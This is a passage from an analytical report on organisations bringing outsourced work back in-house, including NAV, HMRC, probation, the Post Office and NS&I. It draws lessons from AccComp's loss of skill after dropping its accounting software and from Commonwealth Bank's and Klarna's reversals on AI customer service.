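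Closing a dead customer's accounts takes no rare skill, and the bank could hire people without degrees to do it. The work was difficult because the customer might also have a mortgage, a credit card and an insurance policy, each in a different department, and the order of the steps changed from case to case. Staff used process maps and a contact database to find the right colleagues, and the bank also needed to bring over the supplier's team to train its own.

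Written guidance helped less with forged cheques. Staff could check a cheque against a list of known defaulters, but the later checks relied on experience. Ejodame and Oshri give the example of a fraudster who writes a cheque for £1,200 with the "1" in disappearing ink, so that it later reads £200. New kinds of fraud kept appearing, so no manual could cover them all, and the bank's staff had to learn by doing the work. After two years the bank handed cheque clearing to a joint venture with other banks.

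The data centres combined both difficulties. At the insurer, one business unit needed at least 50% more storage and processing speed within four weeks, but the data centre had only 8% of its space free and could use only 5% more energy. Engineers drew and simulated several solutions, which technicians then carried out. Solving the problem required knowledge of both the servers and the business unit's needs.

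The insurer began bringing the work back in-house in August 2010, which took up to 12 months. An IT manager told the researchers that the company was still simplifying its process "even after 5 years", although by the study's dates only about four years could have passed. The drug company was more cautious. Before committing, it ran a pilot to see whether it could meet the standard its users expected, and then it took the work back in stages. Ejodame and Oshri recommend such a pilot when the supplier knows far more than the client.

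The one day and the 12 months can't be compared directly, because the day covers only training and the 12 months cover the whole project. The study does not report how long the distributor's whole project took. It's still plausible that the freight planning was much easier to take back, because the staff could follow instructions and needed little from other departments.

The classification is also based on interviews with few people. Nine of the 14 interviews were at the distributor. Two people described all three returns at the bank, and the other three companies had one interviewee each. All the study's findings about the hardest combination therefore come from three interviews.

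If the pattern holds, a claims department would contain all four kinds of work. Paying for a cracked windscreen is similar to freight planning, while settling a serious injury claim with doctors and lawyers is more like running a data centre. An insurer that uses windscreen claims to estimate how hard it would be to bring the whole department back in-house will underestimate the difficulty, even if most of its claims are for windscreens.

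### Hiring the supplier's staff

The most direct way to recover tacit knowledge was to hire the people who had it, as companies did in at least six of the cases in the review. One was the chemical manufacturer with 40 employees, which negotiated to hire the supplier's on-site staff when it rebuilt its IT department. A manager there complained that a client pays for a supplier's staff to learn its business and then loses them to other customers.

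The service company with 10,000 employees did the same, but it could not find enough network engineers, so it turned to a firm that specialises in such transitions. The firm hired and trained people for six months and then transferred them to the company. Because its staff turnover was high, the company also trained a backup person for each position to avoid losing the same knowledge twice.

Recruiting the supplier's staff depends on the supplier's goodwill. The supplier can make its best people a better offer or move them to another client, and openly trying to recruit them may make it less willing to help bring the rest of the work back in-house. One telecommunications company taught its supplier how to make its products, and the supplier then became a competitor. A participant said the company had to pay "a huge amount" to take back part of one product.

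Companies that could not hire the supplier's staff had slower options. At one software company, four developers from Ukraine sat with the existing team for three months, then went home and started new teams there. Others paired new staff with experienced colleagues or let them learn on the job, as the bank did with its cheques.

An organisation that takes work back from AI agents has only these slower options, because the vendor has no human team doing the work that it could hire. An insurer, for example, could hire its own former claims handlers or those of competitors that have kept theirs, but neither group would know what had changed while the agents did the work. ITServCorp's experience is more encouraging for an insurer that keeps a working team.

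### How far to trust the cases

There are several reasons not to conclude from 23 successes in 24 attempts that bringing work back in-house is safe.

In most cases, the managers who brought the work back in-house were the ones who judged it a success. Researchers interviewed them afterwards and seldom checked their accounts against documents. Molléri and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, so detailed and thin studies count equally in their totals.

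The reviewed studies reported 14 kinds of positive outcome and nine kinds of negative outcome, but 18 of these 23 appeared in only one study each. Two-thirds of the negative kinds occurred at the company that Butler and colleagues studied. That company may have had unusually serious problems, or the researchers may have asked more searching questions. If the second explanation is right, other companies probably had similar problems that nobody recorded.

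Failures are hard to find. Lassenius, Mohagheghi and Seide Molléri (2025), in *Bringing it home*, point out that organisations may not report them, and that those that do are unlikely to use the word "backsourcing", so a search for that word misses them. They found no earlier study that measured costs against benefits. Earlier studies did not clearly state how long it took to bring work back in-house, though most described cases that lasted several years.

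The companies in the recorded cases could still take their work back, and some may have become better at doing it. Thakur-Wernz (2019) argues in *A typology of backsourcing* that companies take work back because their costs or their ability to do the work have changed. Only one of the four types of return in the typology means that the outsourcing failed. The typology is conceptual and still needs testing.

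The cases are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does, and one failure in 24 does not mean that the risk of failure is 4%. Very different companies ran into the same obstacles: missing exit terms, a supplier with little reason to help, and too few people to learn the work.

### Norway's welfare agency

Lassenius and colleagues have since published a much fuller account of one organisation bringing work back in-house. The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) manages about a third of the state budget and had more than 22,000 employees in 2022. After its creation in 2006, it outsourced the development and maintenance of most of its software. In 2016, its IT department planned to take much of this work back, mainly to save money. Over three years, NAV took back more than 100 systems.

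The researchers interviewed 61 people, including nine from the suppliers, and obtained internal records of costs, software releases and faults. This is far more evidence than the earlier cases offer, but it still comes mostly from people who took part in bringing the work back in-house. One of the three researchers also worked for NAV, though not on that project.

NAV divided its systems into ten areas and let each decide how to proceed. Each area took between six months and more than two years from the announcement of the decision to the formal transfer of its last system. Knowledge transfer lasted two to six months, but some interviewees thought new staff needed up to two years to become fully productive.

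In some areas, NAV could take work back only as fast as it could hire. A team lead said that knowledge could not be transferred until NAV had hired someone to receive it. The number of developers grew from 90 to 309 between 2017 and 2021, helped by a campaign to attract programmers to the welfare agency. NAV did not try to poach its suppliers' staff, though some applied for its jobs. Many others stayed as individual consultants in NAV's own teams, often working on the same systems as before.

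The suppliers cooperated, and NAV gave them good reasons to. It did not end any contract early, paid them for the handover and remained a possible customer. NAV took over the systems using the procedure in the existing contracts for passing a system to a new supplier. It also waived penalties for serious faults during the handover, so that its employees could start working on the code before the contracts ended.

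NAV had also kept a good deal of knowledge in-house. It had always run the systems itself, and its other departments employed experts on pensions, sick leave and the laws governing them. In four of the ten areas, staff thought they already knew enough about their systems, though they lacked programming skills. In two, they believed they knew more than the suppliers did. An insurer with four supervisors and no handlers would be in a much weaker position to take work back.

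The results are hard to judge despite the amount of data. Teams went from releasing software four times a year to releasing it whenever it was ready, and users reported fewer faults. But NAV changed its way of working and introduced a new technical platform at the same time, so these improvements may not be due entirely to bringing the work back in-house. The usable fault records begin in June 2017, when the return was already under way. On productivity, 20 people thought it had risen, 11 thought it had fallen and four saw no change, and NAV had no measurements that could show who was right.

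There is also no clear evidence that NAV saved money. Spending on IT staff and consultants stayed roughly level from 2014 to 2021, while the work done rose from 1,400 to about 1,750 person-years. This implies that the cost per person-year fell by about 20%. The study separately reports a larger fall, from 1.8 to 1.1 million kroner, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. In any case, person-years measure time worked rather than output.

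NAV brought only part of this work back in-house. People from outside NAV still did 28% of it in 2021, down from 61% in 2014. NAV also lost some knowledge by bringing the work back. Its functional advisers had spent years explaining the benefits departments' needs to the suppliers, and the new teams had no such role. Many of the advisers left, and their colleagues had to rebuild what the advisers had known about both the benefits and the software.

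## What return cost and how long it took

NAV's spending figures do not separate the cost of its return from other spending. Some British public bodies have estimated their own return costs separately, and a few companies have disclosed parts of theirs. Their contracts ranged from about £22 million to £700 million a year, so the one-off costs are easier to compare when divided by one year's payments to the supplier. A ratio of 0.5 means that leaving cost as much as six months of the old service.

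### A tax authority takes back part of its IT

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which collects British taxes, made the most complete estimate. Its predecessor handed its IT to Capgemini in 2004 under a contract called Aspire, which became the government's largest IT contract and cost around £700 million in 2014–15. The systems were stable but expensive and increasingly out of date. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, described how HMRC planned to leave the contract in a 2016 memorandum for Parliament, *Replacing the Aspire contract*.

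In 2007, HMRC gave up the right to withdraw services from the contract in a renegotiation that also brought savings. In 2009 it promised the suppliers exclusivity and a minimum level of spending. It recovered a limited right to withdraw services in 2011–12. In January 2012 it agreed in principle to take over direct management of the two main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture, but the change took three years.

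In November 2014, HMRC planned to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and bring in up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff. Capgemini accepted a complete exit in December. Two months later, another department announced that it was extending its own IT contract. Capgemini argued that government policy had changed, and now wanted extensions for some services in return for releasing others early. HMRC had also promised savings and extra tax revenue that depended on its IT running without interruption. By March 2016, it had settled on a mixture for the services that Capgemini and Fujitsu provided. Eight would come in-house before June 2017, five would go out to tender, and five would stay with the old suppliers until 2020.

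HMRC's estimate of the programme's cost rose from £557 million in May 2015 to between £654 million and £694 million that November, even though it now planned to take back less and move far fewer staff. The expected discounted net benefit was 30 to 60% lower than under the May plan, mainly because HMRC would keep paying profit margins and overheads on the services it left with suppliers. HMRC accepted this in exchange for a lower risk to tax collection.

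Ministers approved the first stage in July 2015, and 228 supplier staff and contractors had joined a new government-owned company by December. HMRC created the company so that it could pay enough to keep people who understood its old systems without setting a precedent for the whole civil service. By April 2016, HMRC had assessed about two-thirds of its IT workforce. On average, those assessed were not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required.

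HMRC expected to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21. At that rate, a programme costing £700 million would pay for itself in three and a half years. The forecast may be unreliable, because HMRC had recently got another one badly wrong. It had expected to save around £1 billion by outsourcing checks on tax credit claims to the contractor Concentrix, but it ended the contract early with savings of £193 million, according to City AM's *Concentrix £1bn tax credit outsourcing delivered savings of less than a fifth*.

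### Probation in England and Wales

The probation service supervises offenders in the community. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice gave private companies the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders and kept that of high-risk offenders in a public service. The ministry therefore always had its own staff who knew the work, as NAV did.

The private companies ran into financial trouble, and in July 2018 the ministry announced that it would end their contracts in December 2020, 14 months early according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation progress review*. The public service took over in June 2021, 35 months after the announcement. The return brought together staff from 54 organisations, according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *A thematic review of work to prepare for the unification of probation services* (2021). Most of the staff and managers the inspectors spoke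 to supported the return.

Public Finance's *MoJ's probation services contracting 'botched and costly'* puts the extra cost to taxpayers at £467 million, made up of £171 million for ending the contracts and £296 million for keeping the companies stable between 2016 and 2020. Only the £171 million is clearly a cost of return, but part of the £296 million arguably is too, because a customer that cannot immediately replace a failing supplier has to keep it going. Neither sum includes the cost of merging 54 organisations.

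Results then got worse. The service met 26% of its targets in 2024–25, down 24 percentage points from 2021–22, according to Russell Webster (2025), a blogger on criminal justice. Civil Service World's *Union calls for probation to be taken out of civil service control* reports that vacancies among probation officers rose from 14% in 2021 to 21% in 2025. In 2024, managers found they had underestimated the staff needed to manage sentences by about a third, or 5,400 people.

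The return can't have caused all of this. The pandemic overlapped with it, and the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025) judged the earlier privatisation poor value too. But the public service misjudged how many people it needed even though it had done similar work throughout. An organisation with no one left doing the work would have even less to base an estimate on.

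### Early exits by companies and a county council

*IT backsourcing* (McLaughlin and Peppard, 2006) uses press reports, company statements and regulatory filings to list nine outsourcing contracts that ended early. The contracts were meant to run for five to 12 years, but none lasted much longer than five. All nine customers appear to have taken back everything they had outsourced.

In 2001 Bedfordshire County Council signed a 12-year, £267 million contract covering IT, call centres, finance, personnel and support for schools. Problems with new accounting software then made the council miss the deadline for its 2003–04 accounts. The council blamed the supplier, Hyder Business Services, which denied breaking the contract. They settled in August 2005, with the council paying £7.7 million to leave, and the contract ended the following month. The list shows 547 staff transferring from the supplier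 to the council, which helps explain why the change was so fast.

Bank of Scotland signed a ten-year, £700 million contract with IBM in June 2000. It merged with Halifax the next year to form HBOS, which ended the contract in August 2002. HBOS paid tens of millions of pounds in transition costs and penalties. It also struggled to rebuild its management team and to persuade staff who had moved to IBM to come back, although they had left only two years earlier.

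The best-known case is JPMorgan Chase. In December 2002 the bank gave IBM a seven-year, $5 billion contract covering 4,000 staff and contractors, and ended it after 21 months. HBOS had done the same thing two years earlier, although Von Bary and Westner describe JPMorgan's as the first observed case of backsourcing. JPMorgan had a manager with recent experience of taking IT back, which few organisations have. It had just merged with Bank One, whose technology chief had brought that bank's IT back from IBM and AT&T in 2002 and now ran IT for the merged company.

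McLaughlin and Peppard do not say how much JPMorgan's return cost, but they describe other losses. Employees who had changed employer twice worried about their jobs and trusted the company less, and productivity fell. Projects that the contract had delayed were also waiting when the work came back.

Newspaper figures for the cost of taking a function back sometimes include losses from other causes. When the supermarket chain Sainsbury's ended a £1.7 billion contract with Accenture in October 2005, it had already written off £260 million of IT and supply-chain systems. The systems had not worked as planned, and Sainsbury's would have lost the money even if it had kept Accenture.

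One company on record does report a saving. Suncorp, an Australian bank and insurer, bought a rival, GIO, in 2001 and took GIO's IT back from Computer Sciences Corporation. Suncorp claimed the move saved 120 million Australian dollars and created 80 jobs. It already ran very similar systems with its own staff, so it mostly had to add GIO's work to an existing operation.

### Exits that stalled

The Post Office had stronger reasons to leave its supplier than most organisations have. Since 1999, Fujitsu has run Horizon, the system British post offices use for transactions and accounts. Faults in Horizon contributed to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran post offices. The Post Office began looking for new suppliers in 2012 and has since spent more than £600 million on extending the contract, according to Asian Trader. It did not fully own the software, and it bought some of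 the rights only in 2023, for £10 million.

The Post Office tried to build a replacement for Horizon in-house. The budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*, and a former executive told the public inquiry that Horizon would run until the end of 2028 even if everything went to plan. The Post Office has confirmed that it decided to stop the in-house project on 21 January 2025. It then switched to new outside suppliers instead, and TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* put that procurement at £492 million. Accenture is now taking over Horizon from Fujitsu and building part of the new system, while OneView Commerce supplies the software for the counters, according to the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*.

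Meanwhile Fujitsu has to keep the old system going. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), an official procurement notice, covers the year to March 2027 for £41 million and brings the contract's total value to £2,479 million, almost three times the original £847 million. The notice describes Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated versions of programming languages, and adds that "it would not be possible to simply hand this system over". The Post Office wrote this to justify an extension without competition, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. It still plans for Accenture to take over the same system, but gradually, and its *Horizon Replacement Programme* promises that knowledge and key people will move across from Fujitsu.

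National Savings & Investments (NS&I), a state savings bank with 25 million customers, is also years behind schedule. It has outsourced most of its operations since 1999, first to Siemens and then to Atos. In 2020 it set out to replace the Atos contract with five smaller ones by March 2024. NS&I always planned to switch suppliers rather than bring the work in-house, but it did not understand its own operation well enough to divide it up, a problem that also affects organisations taking functions back.

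By March 2024 NS&I had spent £111 million and none of the modernised services was running, according to the National Audit Office's *National Savings & Investments' Business Transformation Programme* (2025). NS&I had awarded two of the five contracts as intended and a third on the second attempt. It cancelled a fourth after signing it and could not agree terms for the fifth. The auditors found that NS&I had little experience of such programmes, too few people with the right skills and no integrated plan, and that it had signed contracts without knowing how they depended on one another. NS&I extended the Atos contract to March 2028 at an estimated cost of £530 million.

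NS&I finally completed a major step in April 2025, when its British call centre staff, around 750 people according to The Stack, moved from Atos to another supplier, Sopra Steria. The Stack also reports evidence to Parliament that the Atos contract could run until 2031. The Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026) concluded that little transformation had taken place.

The US Navy had a similar experience when it tried to replace a network run by Hewlett-Packard with one the government would own. It planned to switch in October 2010, but by April 2009 officials had realised the move was more complex than they had expected, according to Inside Defense's *NGEN Alternatives*. The Navy issued its final tender in 2012, two years late, Defense Daily reported. In 2014 it prepared to extend the old contract by another three months, to the end of September, which would add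 $138 million, or $46 million a month (Federal News Network, *Navy's legacy NMCI network to get another contract extension*, 2014). Even after the switch, the government would still rely on several companies to provide the network's services, according to *Information Technology* (2011), a report by the federal auditor, GAO.

### The costs side by side

The table covers the six cases for which a ratio can be worked out. A dash marks a missing figure.

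| | HMRC, Aspire | Probation | Bedfordshire | HBOS | Post Office, Horizon | NS&I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Part return, part switch | Return | Return | Return | Return abandoned, then switch | Switch, unfinished |
| Annual contract value | £700m | £354m | £22m | £70m | £41m | £177m |
| Years outsourced | 11–13 for returned services | 7 | About 4 | 2 | 27 so far | 27 so far |
| Decision to completion | 2012–2020, planned | 35 months | About a month from settlement | – | Search began in 2012, unfinished | 2020–2028, planned |
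| One-off cost | £654m–£694m, forecast | £171m, termination only | £7.7m, exit payment only | Tens of millions | £1.1bn, forecast | £841m, forecast |
| Staff moved | 228 in first phase | From 54 organisations | 547 | – | Key people, to Accenture | About 750, to Sopra Steria |
| Service problems | – | Fewer targets met after return | Late accounts before exit | – | Ageing system still in use | No modernised service by March 2024 |
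| Savings | £200m a year, forecast | – | – | – | – | Total cost estimate up £1.3bn |
| One-off cost ÷ annual value | 0.93–0.99 | 0.48 | 0.35 | About 0.3–1.3 | 27 | 4.8 |

The ratios come from these calculations:

- **HMRC:** 654 ÷ 700 = 0.93, and 694 ÷ 700 = 0.99. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) gives a higher average of £813 million a year for 2004 to 2014, which would lower the ratio to between 0.80 and 0.85.
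- **Probation:** The ministry paid the companies £2.3 billion over about six and a half years, or £354 million a year, and 171 ÷ 354 = 0.48. Adding the payments that kept the companies stable raises this to 467 ÷ 354 = 1.32.
- **Bedfordshire:** £267 million over 12 years is £22.25 million a year, and 7.7 ÷ 22.25 = 0.35.
- **HBOS:** £700 million over ten years is £70 million a year. If "tens of millions" means between £20 and £90 million, the ratio is between 0.3 and 1.3.
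- **Post Office:** 1,100 ÷ 41 = 27.
- **NS&I:** If the £530 million extension covers the three years from March 2025, it costs £177 million a year, and 841 ÷ 177 = 4.8. The extension leaves out services that have already gone to other suppliers, so the true ratio is probably lower.

The four cases in which work came back, or was due to come back, range from about 0.3 to 1.3. The two in which the organisation also wanted new systems are far higher, so an average of all six would not represent any of them.

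### Why the ratios differ so much

Most of the gap comes from modernisation. The Post Office's £1.1 billion was mainly for building a new system, and it would have had to replace Horizon eventually even if it had developed the old system itself. The £41 million is also an unusually low base, because it covers the upkeep of an old system. Over the life of the contract, the Post Office has paid Fujitsu about £90 million a year, and using that figure would bring the ratio down to 12.

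HMRC's figure is closer to the cost of a return because in 2014 HMRC separated the cost of replacing Aspire from the cost of transforming its IT. But the figure covers new contracts as well as work taken in-house. About a quarter of it is an allowance for optimism in the estimates, and another £100 million or so would pay for moving data off the suppliers' servers if a separate programme failed to do it. Without these two items, HMRC's ratio would be about 0.6.

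Return also costs less when an organisation already owns its systems and data, because it doesn't have to buy them and has less to negotiate. HMRC's budget included buying back assets from its suppliers, and the Post Office had to buy rights to software that its branches had depended on for more than 20 years.

Leaving a contract early usually costs money, but the amount depends only loosely on how much of the contract is left. The Ministry of Justice paid almost six months' worth of fees to leave 14 months early, while Bedfordshire paid about four months' worth to leave roughly eight years early. In Bedfordshire, each side accused or could have accused the other of being at fault, and both wanted to avoid a court case, so the payment reflects their bargaining positions as much as the supplier's lost income.

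Waiting for the contract to end avoids a termination payment but can be expensive if the replacement is not ready. The £530 million for NS&I's extension pays Atos to run the bank's services, so the delay raises the cost of leaving only by the amount that Atos charges above what the new arrangement would have cost.

In several of these cases, staff moved with the work. British employment law generally transfers employees when a service moves to another organisation, so Bedfordshire did not have to recruit 547 people. The ratios therefore leave out much of the recruitment and training that an organisation would have to pay for if it took work back from AI agents. Staff can also leave before the transfer. Capgemini told HMRC that negotiating one group of services at a time was making its employees uncertain and that some were leaving. Capgemini had a commercial interest in saying this because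 it wanted a single deal for all the remaining services, but HMRC changed its approach.

### How reliable the figures are

The sample leans towards large contracts and public failures. Auditors have more reason to examine a troubled savings bank than a small company that quietly rehires its payroll clerks, and McLaughlin and Peppard acknowledge that they could find only the returns that became public. Ordinary returns may well go more smoothly. Small ones may not cost less in proportion to the contract, though, because some costs, such as legal advice and new software, don't shrink with the size of the work. Bedfordshire has the smallest contract in the table and one of the lowest ratios, but its £7.7 million covers only the payment for leaving.

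Omissions like this make returns look cheaper than they are. The probation figure leaves out the cost of merging the organisations, and it is unclear what the HBOS figure includes. Only HMRC's estimate covers a whole programme, and it is a forecast made before most of the work had begun.

Such forecasts can be far too low. NS&I's estimate of its programme cost more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, from £401 million to £841 million, and the National Audit Office warns that these figures are unaudited. An overrun on the same scale would raise HMRC's ratio from about 1 to about 2. HMRC's allowance for optimism would cover only part of it.

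The durations are probably also too short, because they end when responsibility formally changes hands. *NAO flags concerns over Probation Service reform programme* (Dunton, 2025) reports that probation officers adequately assessed the risk of harm in 60% of cases in 2018–19, when private companies still held their contracts, and in 28% in 2024, three years after the return.

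## Cases of work taken back from software and AI

Researchers have studied very few organisations that took work back from software, which has no staff to transfer. The best-documented case concerns accounting software rather than AI agents. When researchers reached the firm, its staff were still struggling to do by hand what the software had done for years.

### An accounting firm drops its software

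AccComp is a pseudonym for a Finnish firm with nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. It keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the case. The researchers had gone to AccComp to ask accountants about automation in general, and three experienced accountants said they could no longer manage part of their work without it.

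That work was fixed-asset accounting, which tracks what a company's buildings, machines and vehicles are worth as they age. It is difficult in Finland because a company can write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax. If a company writes off €20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts this year but deducts only €15,000 for tax, someone has to record the other €5,000 and carry it forward. Otherwise the gap grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The law offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

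Before 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought a specialised program. An accountant entered an asset's cost and how to depreciate it, and the program did the calculations, matched the tax figures to the accounts and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. Its vendor updated it whenever the law changed. The program also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant remembered pasting straight into her replies. The accountants trusted the program completely because it hardly ever went wrong.

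The two published accounts disagree on how long this lasted. The 2023 paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, gives over a decade and starts its timeline in 2005. Seven years is more likely, because the team leader who managed the program's introduction had only just joined the firm when it began, and he had been there for nine years in November 2016, which means he joined around 2007.

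In 2015 AccComp's management decided to replace several systems with a single one for the whole company. They wanted everyone on the same platform and had no complaint about the fixed-asset program. But the new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel.

Nobody had a full list of what the old program did. Managers did not know how much of the work it handled, and the accountants could not tell them because some steps had happened without their noticing. When the accountants requested features for the new system, they left out ones they did not know they needed. One accountant recalled that the people planning the change had dropped the function that allocated the differences between tax and accounting depreciation because they thought it was a "luxury feature".

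As a result, neither the new system nor the accountants made these allocations. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. By then the staff could not work out the right figures themselves. AccComp hired consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the missing amounts with an Excel model and produced correct tax reports. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) report that the allocations had been missing for two years.

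Clients received wrong figures, and some asked how they could trust AccComp's numbers in future. Neither paper puts a sum on this harm. One accountant thought the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected the figures. AccComp also paid for consultants, training and many more hours of work. An accountant who had handled fixed assets on the side now spent most of her time on them.

### Three kinds of attention

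AccComp still had a team responsible for the work, unlike the insurer that keeps four of its 40 claims handlers. Its accountants remained legally responsible for their clients' records, but they lost the ability to do the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute this to lapses in three kinds of attention.

| Kind of attention | What the program did | What the accountants stopped doing |
|---|---|---|
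| Following the steps of the work (activity awareness) | Calculated and allocated depreciation | Thinking about how it reached a figure |
| Keeping up with the rules (competence maintenance) | Received updates when tax law changed | Learning the changes themselves |
| Checking the result (output assessment) | Produced a finished tax form | Examining the form before sending it |

AccComp's accountants could press a key to see the logic behind a calculation, and the program's vendor ran training courses. The explanations were much easier to read than an AI agent's logs, but the accountants rarely looked at them. One accountant remembered losing interest during internal training because the program would apply the new rules anyway. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have increased reliance on the program, because accountants felt reassured that they could look things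 up if they had to.

The firm had also made one accountant, its "key user", responsible for learning the rules and teaching them to colleagues. The outside courses were optional for the others, and nobody tested what they knew. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost the person it had relied on to maintain its knowledge when it most needed that knowledge. An organisation that keeps only a few experts runs the same risk, because the decision to change the system may drive them out.

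One of the accountants, whom the researchers call Sue, had long experience of fixed assets and had lost some of her skill. Another, whom they call Amy, had joined at around the time the program arrived and had never learned to do the harder parts by hand, so she had no earlier skill in them to refresh. The proportion of people like Amy grows with time. With the 15% yearly turnover assumed for the insurer, and every leaver replaced, more than half of a team could be newcomers after five years.

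The head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting very well, but her expertise did not prevent any of this. She was surprised to find that an accountant could explain a figure only by saying that it came from the program's report, because she had little reason to ask about the figures as long as the reports were right.

### How reliance on the program reinforced itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a feedback loop. People can make a burdensome task easier by practising until they are good at it, which takes a long time, or by giving it to a program, which helps at once. Both work, but the program works so well that people stop practising. Their skill declines, and doing the task by hand would now be even more of a burden than before, which makes the program harder to give up. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee instead of sleeping enough.

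A second loop involves management. The program saves time, so the unit performs better, and managers see no harm that would justify paying for training. They let the training lapse, and the accountants become even less attentive. "All was well as long as we had FAMSyst in use," the team leader recalled, using the researchers' name for the program.

In Heydari's model of delegation, managers hand over more work because each yearly comparison makes people look worse next to AI. AccComp's managers made no such comparison, so they did not notice the decline in their accountants' skills. The program's reliability contributed to that decline, because if it had made mistakes every month, the accountants would have had to keep practising to find and correct them.

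The loop also strengthens the vendor's position. The vendor kept its knowledge as the accountants' knowledge declined, and AccComp had to pay the vendor by the hour to get some of it back. AccComp could do this because the vendor was still in business and willing to help a customer that had just left.

The evidence for the loop is thinner than the diagram suggests. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four of the 16 had lost skill themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived, so the size of the loss is unknown, and people may misremember how skilled they used to be. The researchers built the model to explain this one case. They then showed it to other professional accountants, who found it relevant to their work, but this did not test whether the model is true. The 2018 and 2023 papers share many of their interviews, so they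 count as one case.

Poor planning was partly to blame. Management removed a function without finding out what it did, and even a fully skilled team might have missed the allocations for a month or two. But a skilled team would probably have noticed the gap before its clients did, and would not have needed the vendor to fix it.

### Two years of relearning

The accountants relearned the work mostly by doing it. They could still open the old program to view the records of longstanding clients, and they copied its tax forms into Excel and worked backwards from the figures to the rules. This solved the simpler cases. They also read the program's manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. When a new problem came up, they discussed it as a group and wrote the solution in manuals for the next person.

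AccComp ran workshops built around example cases and sent its accountants on courses at the chamber of commerce. This time attendance was compulsory. It also changed the job of its team leaders, who used to say what was right or wrong. They now helped only when the rest of the team could not find an answer, so that the knowledge would no longer depend on one person.

The accountants' skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the decision to drop the program. Neither paper gives a date by which the team met the old standard without help, so AccComp probably needed more than two years. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system, but expected its accountants to understand them.

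The accounting manager was frustrated that management had dropped the program without an equivalent replacement, and he thought profit margins in outsourced accounting were too thin for so much manual work. But he also valued having staff who could tell when a number looked wrong.

AccComp had advantages that another organisation might lack. Its team was already in place, it could still read the old records, and the rules it had to relearn were mostly in published law. A conventional program also applies the same rule every time, so people can work out the rule from enough results. The insurer's claims agents may treat similar claims differently after a change of model or a small change in their instructions, so working backwards from their decisions would be less reliable. However, an AI agent can answer a trainee's questions and set practice cases, as long as the organisation can still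 use it during the return. An insurer would lose that help if its vendor went bankrupt or its regulator ordered it to stop using the agents immediately.

### A bank cancels its job cuts

The AI cases are less well documented, and the evidence for them comes mainly from what companies have told reporters. In most of them, the company did not take back a whole function.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia came close to handing over part of its telephone service. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones.

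In August the bank reversed the cuts but kept the bot. It apologised and admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided it did not need the jobs. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move to other work at the bank or leave.

The reversal was quick because the bank still had most of the people and knowledge when it changed its mind, about a month after the announcement. The case is closer to a cancelled handover than a return, and it shows how easy a change of mind can be before the staff have gone. The reversal also depended on someone outside management having the information to dispute the figures and a tribunal in which to do so. Many organisations have neither, and a manager who relies on the first month of call data may not discover the mistake until the team has dispersed.

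### Klarna's two-thirds

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example of a firm changing its mind about AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and had resolved them in less than two minutes on average, according to CX Dive. It also told shareholders that the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees, Finextra reports.

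In May 2025, about 15 months after that announcement, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna started a pilot in which people could log in from home to work as customer service agents, much as drivers log in to Uber. Many readers took this to mean that Klarna was replacing its AI with people.

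Klarna's pilot with human customer service agents was closer to backsourcing from call centres than to taking work back from AI. The AI assistant still handled two-thirds of all inquiries when the pilot began, the same share as in its first month. People had always handled the rest, and most of them worked for outside suppliers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Siemiatkowski as hoping that the new agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whose work Klarna outsourced. Even the comparison with backsourcing depends on counting freelancers as Klarna's own staff. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that freelance customer service agents were the only exception to Klarna's policy of not replacing people who left, and that the company was "very much still AI-first".

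Reports about job losses are just as easy to misread. The figure of 700 is an estimate of how much work the assistant did, not a count of people Klarna dismissed. Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce fell 24% in a year, from 5,000 to 3,800, through natural attrition. CX Today's *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* gives a reduction of 40% and says the company let these staff go because of AI. The two figures may cover different periods, but people who leave and are not replaced have not been dismissed. Klarna did not promise to refill the jobs either, and ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski told an audience in London that the change did not necessarily mean rehiring on a large scale.

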